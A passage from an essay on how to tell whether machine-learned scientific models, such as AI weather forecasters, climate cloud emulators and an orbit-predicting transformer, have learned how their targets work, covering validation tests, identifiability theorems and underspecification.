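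Comparison with observations works on a learned model as it does on a simulation, provided the observations were not used to train or calibrate the model. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish validation from cross-validation, a standard machine learning technique that repeatedly holds back part of a dataset for testing. The held-back data come from the same conditions as the rest, so a good score is little evidence that the model will work in new conditions. Comparisons with rival methods also need care. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning had outperformed standard methods on equations of fluid flow, and 79% of those papers had used weak versions of the standard methods for comparison.

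A model can predict protein structures accurately without capturing how proteins fold. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, to the near-complete library of known single-domain structures, which means that new proteins rarely differ much from the training data. AlphaFold can correctly predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain while leaving out conditions the fold depends on, since in nature the chain never takes this shape alone or without the iron-bearing haem group.

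Methods for estimating a simulation's uncertainty only partly work on a learned model. A learned model has all of a simulation's sources of uncertainty and two more: sampling error, because the training data are finite, and optimisation error, because training may not find the best weights. Researchers can estimate both by training several networks. According to Jakeman and colleagues, they cannot reliably estimate the error that comes from a purely learned model having the wrong structure. Retraining doesn't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

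Only the last of Jakeman and colleagues' 16 recommendations comes close to addressing a model's internals. They recommend that researchers explain how a model reaches its predictions and support any claim of interpretability with quantitative evidence, so that experts can compare the model's behaviour with scientific knowledge. They suggest evidence such as robustness to changes in inputs and parameters, and agreement between changes in the output and changes in the real system, both of which test behaviour. They offer no procedure for finding out what an internal state refers to and no standard for judging whether someone has succeeded. This gap is tolerable for a glacier network that only has to imitate a trusted simulation. It is more serious when the aim is to explain, because they themselves ask modellers to check physical fidelity in that case.

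### Giving a network weather it has never seen

Weather is a good test case for these methods because physicists know a lot about the atmosphere. A typical learned weather model takes the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid and predicts the state some hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a longer forecast. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The training does not require the network to obey the laws of motion.

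Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, examined Pangu-Weather with four experiments that have well-known outcomes. They first had to make the average atmosphere stand still, since the network would normally change it at every step. Let N be the network, x the state of the atmosphere and x̄ its seasonal average. Each step was

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

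The bracket is the change the network makes to the average state. Subtracting it means that a run started at x̄ stays there unless something disturbs it. The term f is an optional push, such as steady heating. Any change was therefore the network's response to the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because training had imposed no limit on how fast a signal could travel.

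It did not. One experiment lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by up to 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. Air should begin to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. After one hour the added wind was about 5 metres per second and pointed inwards. After three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, and after six it ran almost parallel to the contours of the pressure surface. The low had filled from 100 metres to 58. Near the equator, where the rotation has less effect, the wind turned more slowly, as it should.

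Steady heating near the equator produced the wind pattern that theory predicts, followed by waves that spread into higher latitudes over about 20 days. A disturbance of the North Pacific jet stream grew into realistic storms in winter and much weaker ones in summer. A weak low in the tropical Atlantic became a hurricane only if its initial pressure was more than about 5 hPa below normal. A strong low died away when the experimenters removed all the water vapour.

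These experiments are better evidence than another month of accurate forecasts, because their starting states were smoother than anything in the training data and a memorised pattern would have helped little. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively, did not run the same ones on a physics-based model, and claim only qualitative agreement. They also needed theory at every step, because nobody has observed a steady, average atmosphere with a local disturbance added to it.

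### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a network that had seen only weaker storms could forecast the strongest. They retrained FourCastNet, another learned weather model, after removing every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons, along with a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other networks on a dataset of the same size that kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset, each from different random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

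The networks trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather as well as the control networks and tracked strong storms about equally well, but they failed to predict the storms' intensity. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 control forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in these data, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa. These forecasts came from running five networks from 51 slightly different starting states, so a forecaster who relied on their agreement would have been confident in a wrong forecast.

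When strong storms were left out of the training data for only one ocean basin, the networks could still forecast some of them there, apparently by learning from the other basin. Deep lows outside the tropics did not help, probably because they get their energy differently. So the networks generalised across places when the dynamics were similar, but they could not extend a relationship from weak storms to strong ones.

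Sun and colleagues also tested a law. Above the layer of air near the surface, the forces in a tropical storm should nearly balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the centre, Z the height of a pressure surface, V the wind around the storm, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a measure of the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of pressure, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis effects. ERA5 satisfies this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had trained on all the data and predicted the storm's pressure fairly well. Comparing forecast pressures with observed ones would not have revealed this error.

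Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real record-breaking weather. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind at a grid point exceeded anything in the data for 1979 to 2017, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020 (one heatwave can account for many of them). Most of the learned models forecast ordinary temperature and wind better than HRES, a leading physics-based model. On the records, HRES did better at nearly all lead times, and the learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Choosing only cases where a record occurred could favour a model that predicts too many records, so Zhang and colleagues also selected cases where a model had forecast one, and HRES still did better.

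Newer learned models have forecast hurricanes well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's FGN with the European weather centre ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread expresses uncertainty, on storms of at least hurricane strength in 2025. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts was still miscalibrated.

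This success is consistent with the failures above. Sun and colleagues note that a storm's track depends largely on the surrounding large-scale winds, which are common in the training data even when the storm is exceptional. Most storms in a season also resemble earlier ones. FGN's success is a strong reason to use it to forecast tracks in the present climate, but a much weaker reason to trust its intensity forecast for an unprecedented storm. Zhang and colleagues did not test FGN, so it may do better on record-breaking events than the models they tested.

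More surprisingly, Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's forecasts preserved the tendency of stronger storms to have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in the forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable at each place separately, so it did not directly reward getting the combination right. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not show FGN has learned a physical mechanism. A rank correlation is also a weaker test than checking the balance of forces, because it would stay the same if every storm's wind were 20% too weak for its pressure.

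The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones. FGN's intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds. A network can therefore match its reference data because it reproduces the errors in that data.

### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

Small disturbances in the atmosphere should grow very fast at first and then spread to larger scales. As a result, each further reduction in the initial error adds less forecasting time than the last. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use "butterfly effect" in this strict sense and found that learned models in their usual form lack it. Small errors in these models grow at the same steady rate whatever their size, so in principle cutting the initial error by the same factor always adds the same amount of forecasting time.

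They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing make this almost impossible for a physics-based model. Heat in a metal bar evens out over time, for example, and a calculation that reverses the process magnifies tiny errors without limit. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted the past with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a matching network that predicted the future.

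Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced both oddities to what the training data leave out. They used a simplified mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times made accurate forecasts, ran backwards successfully and had no butterfly effect. When the same architecture was trained on every variable at every time step, errors grew quickly and the backward runs diverged, as in the true system, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Networks trained on slow variables alone mostly kept their unphysical behaviour even with the shortest time step. This suggests that the missing variables matter and that the number of steps does not fully explain Pangu-Weather's decline.

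Behaving like the target therefore conflicted with predicting it well. The missing butterfly effect may be harmless or even helpful in a forecast for next week, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider it a potential fault in climate projections over decades. They also warn against treating physics-based models as the final standard. Those models have known shortcomings, so a network that disagrees with one is not necessarily wrong. Theory can show that a learned model behaves unusually, but whether this makes the model inadequate depends on its purpose.

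### Can a network stand in for a cloud?

Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, argues that learned components make climate models less reliable. The paper's main example is a 2018 study by Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, who trained a nine-layer network on a year of output from a detailed simulation of clouds and put it into a global climate model in place of the usual cloud formula. The combined model reproduced the simulated climate well and ran stably with sea surfaces up to 3 degrees warmer, but at 4 degrees the tropical rain belt blurred and unrealistic patterns appeared. Kawamleh lists three more studies in which learned models failed to generalise, although one concerned simple chaotic equations, not clouds.

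Kawamleh's explanation is that the network does not represent the processes that form clouds, even indirectly. A conventional cloud formula contains assumptions that scientists can test separately. For example, some models assumed that cumulus clouds form only in unstable air, and scientists became less confident in them when observations showed more convection where instability was lower. A network has no such assumptions to test, so scientists can only check how well its output fits the data. That fit is weak evidence because modellers had already tuned the detailed simulation to observations before they trained the network to match it. Kawamleh argues that this check is not independent even if the quantities tuned in the simulation, such as details of cloud droplets, differ from those used to judge the result, because researchers train the network on temperature and wind and then judge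 it by the same quantities.

The best reply comes from changing the network's inputs. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) replaced specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, with relative humidity, that vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold. Suppose the warmest air in the training data can hold 20 grams per kilogram. Air that is 4 degrees warmer can hold about 26 grams, so its specific humidity may be higher than any value in the training data. Relative humidity is 100% for saturated air in both climates. This change, together with a similar rescaling of the outputs, substantially improved predictions for a climate 4 degrees warmer, but some errors remained because convection reaches higher in warmer air.

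*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) extended the idea to more inputs and tested it in three atmospheric models. Transforming each additional input made the networks generalise better almost everywhere on the globe. The method has since become a standard baseline. *CERA* (2025), for instance, compares its own approach with it in a simulation with sea surfaces 4 degrees warmer.

These results undermine Kawamleh's diagnosis. The improved networks still contain no equations for convection, so a network can generalise to a warmer climate without representing the process explicitly. The original failure also does not show that the first network had learned nothing about convection, since a network may capture a relationship correctly within its training range and extrapolate it badly. But the researchers knew which quantities to transform because they understood thermodynamics. Kawamleh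 is right that fit to the training climate is not enough and that physical knowledge adds reliability. That knowledge can enter through the choice of inputs instead of a description of the process.

### What each method tests

Some of these methods need more theory of the target than others, and this matters most when researchers want to know how a model behaves under changed conditions. Sun and colleagues could test such a change with little theory because they could check the model against real Category 5 storms. Hakim and Masanam needed more theory because their disturbances never happened, so they had no observations to check against.

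| Method | Transfers? | What it tests in a learned model | Role of theory about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | In part | The training software | None |
| Convergence | In part | How far outputs depend on data, size and random start | None, but most networks lack a mathematical theory of the expected rate |
| Benchmark solutions | Whole, where answers are known | Behaviour under change | Supplies the answers |
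| Subsystem tests | Only in hybrid models | Outputs of one component | Says what the component should compute |
| Sensitivity analysis | Whole | Behaviour under change | Needed to judge the response |
| Comparison with ordinary observations | Whole | Outputs only | Little |
| Comparison with conditions withheld from training | Whole | Behaviour under change | Helps choose what to withhold |
| Uncertainty estimates | In part | Spread and calibration of outputs | Needed where observations run out |

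None of these methods examines an internal state, so none of the output or behaviour tests in the table could distinguish the two staircase networks.

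## Do the data settle which internal representation is right?

It is easy to build networks that have different internals and identical outputs, and the staircase pair is only one example. The simplest recipe uses layers that multiply and add, with no ReLU. Suppose two streams feed a river, and a network has to compute the total flow x₁ + x₂ from the flow in each stream. Network C keeps the two flows in separate hidden neurons and adds them in the last layer. Network D computes their sum and their difference, then reads only the sum. Let W₁ hold the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, with a semicolon between the rows of a matrix:

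- Network C: W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], W₂ = [1 1]
- Network D: W₁ = [1 1; 1 −1], W₂ = [1 0]

Each network outputs W₂W₁x, and W₂W₁ is [1 1] in both, so they give the same output for every input. For flows of 3 and 5, the hidden activity is (3, 5) in C and (8, −2) in D, but both output 8.

Multiplying C's hidden layer by the matrix Q = [1 1; 1 −1] turns it into D, provided that the output weights undo the change. Any other invertible Q would do as well, because

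(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this freedom to make a linear network's hidden activity form the shape of an elephant, although the network's task was to place items in a hierarchy. A ReLU network has less freedom because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so most choices of Q would change the output. Its neurons can still be reordered, rescaled or duplicated. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its activity for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

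Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that matching outputs does not fix the internals, therefore holds far beyond the staircase. But training may still favour some of the possible internals over others. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least sensitive to random errors in their weights all share one pattern of similarity between inputs, which the training data determine. Neither resistance to noisy inputs nor accuracy on new data narrows the choice in this way. If training favours networks that tolerate errors in their weights, it has an inductive bias towards some representations. That bias could help or hinder a match with the target system, depending on what that system is.

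### Causes that can be rotated

Networks C and D receive the two flows directly, but scientists often have only measurements that mix several hidden causes. They then also need to know whether the data determine what those causes are. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. In symbols, if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every possible observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

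Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give the example of a simulated coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. The computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is exactly the same, about 69%, for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4, and no number of tosses can show which setting the computer used.

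Hidden causes can have the same problem. Let s = (s₁, s₂) be two independent causes, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the measurements be x = As for some unknown matrix A. The probability density of the causes is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the causes leaves it unchanged. For any rotation R, the causes s′ = Rs and the matrix A′ = AR⁻¹ produce the same measurements. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

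s₁′ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and s₂′ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

which, apart from scale and sign, are the sum and difference in Network D. These new causes are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so even someone who knew that the true causes had this form could not choose between the pairs.

The ambiguity disappears if the causes are not Gaussian. Suppose each of two causes is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When their sum is not zero, their difference must be zero, so the rotated pair, made up of the sum and difference, is not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover causes from linear mixtures. If the causes are independent and at most one is Gaussian, only their order, scale and sign remain undetermined.

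### Two impossibility theorems

Real measurements are rarely linear mixtures of their causes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to separate the data into independent components. The theorem assumes that each data point is drawn independently from the same distribution.

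You can construct a false solution using only percentiles. Given two sensors, let z₁ be the percentile of the first sensor's reading among all its readings, and let z₂ be the percentile of the second sensor's reading among cases where the first sensor read the same. Whatever the first reading was, z₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so z₁ and z₂ are independent. Yet z₁ is just the first sensor's reading on a new scale, and starting with the second sensor would give a different pair. If independence were enough to identify the hidden causes, the first sensor's reading would always be one of them, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) rightly call absurd in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction produces independent components even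 when the real causes were dependent.

The second theorem concerns disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which changing one factor in the world changes only one coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) consider two or more independent factors z with a joint probability density. They prove that for infinitely many one-to-one functions f, f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere. Someone who sees only images, for instance, cannot tell whether the underlying factors are an object's position and size or two mixtures of them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*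 (2020) adds that even infinite data would not resolve this ambiguity.

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data without labels or other assumptions, but a method may still succeed on a particular dataset if its inductive bias suits the structure of the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, with six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models disentangled the factors well, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those models without labels for the true factors, which a scientist without a theory of the target does not have.

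### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Weather data break one assumption of the 1999 theorem, because each hour resembles the one before. Such structure can help an observer choose between representations. In the example of the two Gaussian causes, suppose the observer knows which measurements come from day and which from night. Both causes have variance 1 by day, but the first has variance 4 at night. The rotated pair is uncorrelated by day but has covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 at night, so the observer can reject it. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated pair would have stayed uncorrelated, and knowing the time would not have helped.

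Theorems of this type therefore require the causes to vary enough, and in different ways. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) uses an extra observed variable, such as the time of day, to recover causes from nonlinear mixtures. The causes must be independent of one another once the extra variable is known. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a related method in which a network learns to distinguish real pairs of successive measurements from pairs in shuffled order. With unlimited data and successful training, the network's features match the hidden causes.

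Even then, more than one representation can be right, though the differences may not matter. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual standard, under which each learned coordinate must match one cause, but the order and scale of the coordinates may differ. A representation could hold temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Under a weaker standard, the learner only has to separate groups of causes, so it might mix the eastward and northward wind but keep both separate from temperature.

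Causal representation learning aims to recover hidden variables and the causal relations between them, often from experiments. A perfect intervention sets one hidden variable regardless of its usual causes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 result that, for linear systems, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduced the number of experiments by allowing each one to change several variables. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, and the experimenter needn't know which variables each experiment changed. Ten experiments could give each of 1,000 variables its own pattern of changed and unchanged, which suggests why so few might be enough. Lee and colleagues also give guarantees for finite data, while most earlier theorems assume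 unlimited data.

Data from different environments can replace designed experiments. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that researchers don't have to change the variables one at a time if the causal mechanisms differ enough between environments and the mixing function stays fixed. Other results need neither experiments nor multiple environments. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts the mixing process, for example through sparsity, where each cause influences only some of the measurements. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gets a unique answer from ordinary observations if the hidden variables are discrete, such as on or off, and have sparse links to the measurements.

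Most of these theorems apply to learners whose form matches the assumed model. Their guarantees don't extend to an ordinary forecasting network merely because its training data vary over time.

### Are the assumptions theory in disguise?

Each assumption is a theoretical constraint, but it is much weaker than a full theory. Someone can know that each instrument responds to only a few causes without knowing what those causes are. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that learned representations have no support from theory, leaves out this kind of partial support.

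*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) takes as given both the causal graph and the variables that each experiment changes, so a scientist must already know much of what the method would otherwise have to discover. Assuming a fixed mixing function also means assuming that the instruments do not change. If a satellite's sensor drifts between two periods, a method that relies on this assumption may attribute the drift to the atmosphere. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states the general condition that changes across environments can identify a representation only if the model restricts which parts of the mechanisms and the measurement may change.

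| Assumption | What it requires of the target or the data | How far it can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time or between environments | Causes or mechanisms vary in sufficiently different ways, while the measurement stays the same | New environments can contradict the whole set of assumptions; checking the instruments takes separate evidence |
| Interventions | Each experiment changes some causes and leaves the other mechanisms alone | Best where the experimenter controls the causes |
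| Sparsity | Each measurement depends on few causes | Mostly together with the rest of the model |
| Known causal graph | The stated causes and links are the real ones | By earlier theory or separate experiments |

Testing such assumptions together leaves a problem that *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with two imaginary hospitals. At both, a learned representation flags patients as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do. The hospitals differ only in the share of patients who have sepsis, which is 30% at the first and 70% at the second. Among flagged patients, 27 in 34 have sepsis at the first hospital and 21 in 22 at the second, so about 68% of flagged patients die at the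 first and 77% at the second.

This gap could also arise because the disease, or its treatment, works differently at the two hospitals. A second model, in which this is true and the flag is always right, produces exactly the same records. With more patients, an analyst could measure the gap more precisely but still could not tell which model is right. Equal death rates would not have shown which is right either, because differences within the flagged group can cancel out.

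The comparison still has some use, because if the death rates differ, at least one of the analyst's assumptions must be false. The records don't show which one, as in Duhem's problem about testing hypotheses together, but outside knowledge can narrow the options. If the analyst knew that the flag's error rate was the same everywhere and below about 6%, differences between the hospitals' patients could not explain the whole gap. Shahin and colleagues also prove that giving every patient the same test at every hospital can settle the question if the result captures everything about the patient's physiology that affects survival, but knowing that a test does this requires medical theory.

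### A tunnel of light

Gamella, Bing and Runge tried three methods on a real experiment whose hidden causes they controlled (*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, 2025). A light source shone through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera. The five causes were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

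None of the methods recovered the causes consistently. One that uses interventions scored 0.89 out of 1 on images from a noise-free simulator but only 0.29 on real images, and it found very different causal graphs in each of five runs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise in the light source and camera, since the method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image. A second method recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when it also received almost direct measurements of the angles. A third, designed for data that change over time, failed on both real and simulated images, so its training may have caused the failure.

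These results concern methods from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may do better. They still show that an assumption that looks harmless in a theorem can fail in a laboratory. Gamella and colleagues could see the failure because they had set the causes themselves. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out that scoring is difficult even with known causes, because each score relies on assumptions about how the causes are distributed and how many coordinates the representation has. The recovered coordinates are also unlabeled. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that disentanglement takes no account of human concepts, so someone would still have to work out that the fourth coordinate is a filter angle.

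### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks C and D agree on every possible input, but in practice developers usually know only that two models do equally well on a test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar scores on data like the training data. Those models may behave differently when conditions change.

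A standard model of an epidemic illustrates how. Each infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Both rows below give growth of 0.3 per day, so they fit early case counts equally well, but their predictions for later in the epidemic are very different.

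| Infection rate β | Days infectious D | Early growth per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 40% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the peak it predicted depended on the value of D at which they started the fitting. The well-known remedy is for doctors to measure how long patients stay infectious, which adds knowledge of the target that the case counts don't contain.

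D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a neural network that classifies images, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on these. They also trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. These copies varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them were about equally well calibrated on every familiar type of camera but differed clearly in calibration on the new one.

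Copies with equal test scores must still differ inside if they respond differently to a new camera, so equal test scores are even weaker evidence about internals than equal outputs on every input. But the ambiguity left by equal test scores is easier to reduce, because a new observation can rule out some candidates. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which can reject a model that behaves badly under the particular changes it will face in use.

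### How far is this underdetermination?

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits a rival theory equally well. Sometimes further evidence could distinguish the rivals, as with the two epidemics in their early weeks. In other cases no possible observation could. In Newton's mechanics, for instance, no experiment could show whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. If the output is the only evidence, C and D are rivals of this second kind.

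The comparison fails because people can inspect and change the inside of a network. Setting the second hidden neuron to zero makes C leave out the second stream but doesn't change D's output. This lets people tell which of the two networks they have, which they could never do from the outputs alone. In a large network, several explanations may fit the same internal activity, and separately trained networks sometimes agree more than one would expect from these theorems, but both have to be studied by experiment.

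Knowing which representation a network has doesn't settle whether it is the right one for the target. C matches the two streams better because each neuron corresponds to one of them. For two identical pendulums joined by a spring, physicists would prefer D's version, the sum and difference of the angles, because each oscillates at a single frequency when the swings are small. Both versions carry the same information, so which one is "right" can depend on what the scientist wants to explain.

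If the target has definite parts, experiments on it can provide the missing evidence. An electrician could cut the staircase wire that carries current when only the top switch is up. The lamp would then light only when the bottom switch alone is up. Setting the first hidden neuron of Network B to zero changes its predictions in exactly the same way, but no single neuron in Network A has this effect when set to zero. This comparison doesn't require a theory of what the network should have learned, but it does require knowing that the circuit contains a wire to cut.

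## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned how its target works?

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This was enough to predict a planet's position, but it didn't explain the ellipse and applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also accounts for tides and falling stones. A network trained on orbits might learn something like Kepler's geometry, something like Newton's forces, or neither, and could predict well in each case. The theorems on non-uniqueness don't establish which of these training will produce, but for orbits, researchers can compare the result with a known law.

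Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment of this kind that other groups have since repeated and disputed. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, ignoring the planets' weak pull on one another. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), so that a position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

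On new solar systems, the transformer's forecasts had an R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. A high score is easy to get here, because planets move so little between observations that repeating a planet's last position would already score above 0.99. But even 100 steps ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that always gave the last known position.

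### What a network learns from a few examples

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics by studying how it learns new tasks. They chose not to examine its internal activity, partly because findings from that approach may not reflect how a network behaves on new data. A few examples always fit many functions, so every learner has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to do so. If training on orbits had given the network something like Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations should depend on masses, relative positions and velocities.

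They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read internal activity as an ordinary probe does. For a target with a finite number of states and yes/no outputs, it has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which is a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. They give each state an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of inputs with these labels. They do this 100 times, with new labels each time.
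3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that they continue its training from the weights it already has.
4. They compare the copies' predictions on other inputs.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and P is a probability over datasets and pairs of inputs, the two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

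R-IB measures how well the network respects states, by giving inputs in the same state the same prediction. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes them. As an invented example, suppose a walker starts on the first of three squares in a corridor, and each input is a list of moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. Four fine-tuned copies might predict:

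| Copy | Right (square 2) | Right, right, left (square 2) | Right, right (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four copies give the same prediction for the two inputs that end on square 2, so R-IB is 0.75. The predictions differ in three of the eight comparisons between inputs that end on different squares (two per copy), so D-IB is 0.375.

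These raw scores are hard to interpret because arbitrary labels agree half the time even for different states. An ideal network would therefore have a raw D-IB of only about 0.5, and a network that labeled every input at random, with equal probability, would score 0.5 on both measures. If we double R-IB and subtract 1, and double D-IB, the ideal network scores 1 on both. The example then scores 0.5 on R-IB and 0.75 on D-IB.

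Vafa and colleagues publish rescaled scores, but they describe 1 as perfect beside the main results and 0 as perfect in an appendix. The numbers fit only the first description. One published D-IB is 0.99, and raw disagreement between yes/no predictions can't get close to that, because at least two of any three predictions must agree. Even after rescaling, D-IB and R-IB mean little separately, because a network that guesses by coin toss scores 1 on D-IB and 0 on R-IB, while one that always gives the same answer scores 0 on D-IB and 1 on R-IB.

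Orbits need a different version, because their states vary continuously and two orbits almost never share one. Here the labels were linear functions of the state. The standard of comparison was an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. For each pair of inputs, Vafa and colleagues measured how similar the predictions were:

I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

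If the transformer generalised from Newtonian states, it would give similar predictions for the same pairs of states as the oracle did. But it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Five laws of gravity from one network

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer predicted the force at the other points poorly. An oracle that copied from the two most similar labelled states did well with the same share of labels, so the labels were enough for a learner that had the right state.

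They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to the predictions, searching through combinations of simple functions for a formula that fit. This recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions, but gave a different formula for each of the five samples of the transformer's predictions, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the transformer's five formulas didn't include the distance.

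Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. More likely, none of the formulas the search found described that function well, and each fitted incidental features of its sample. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law.
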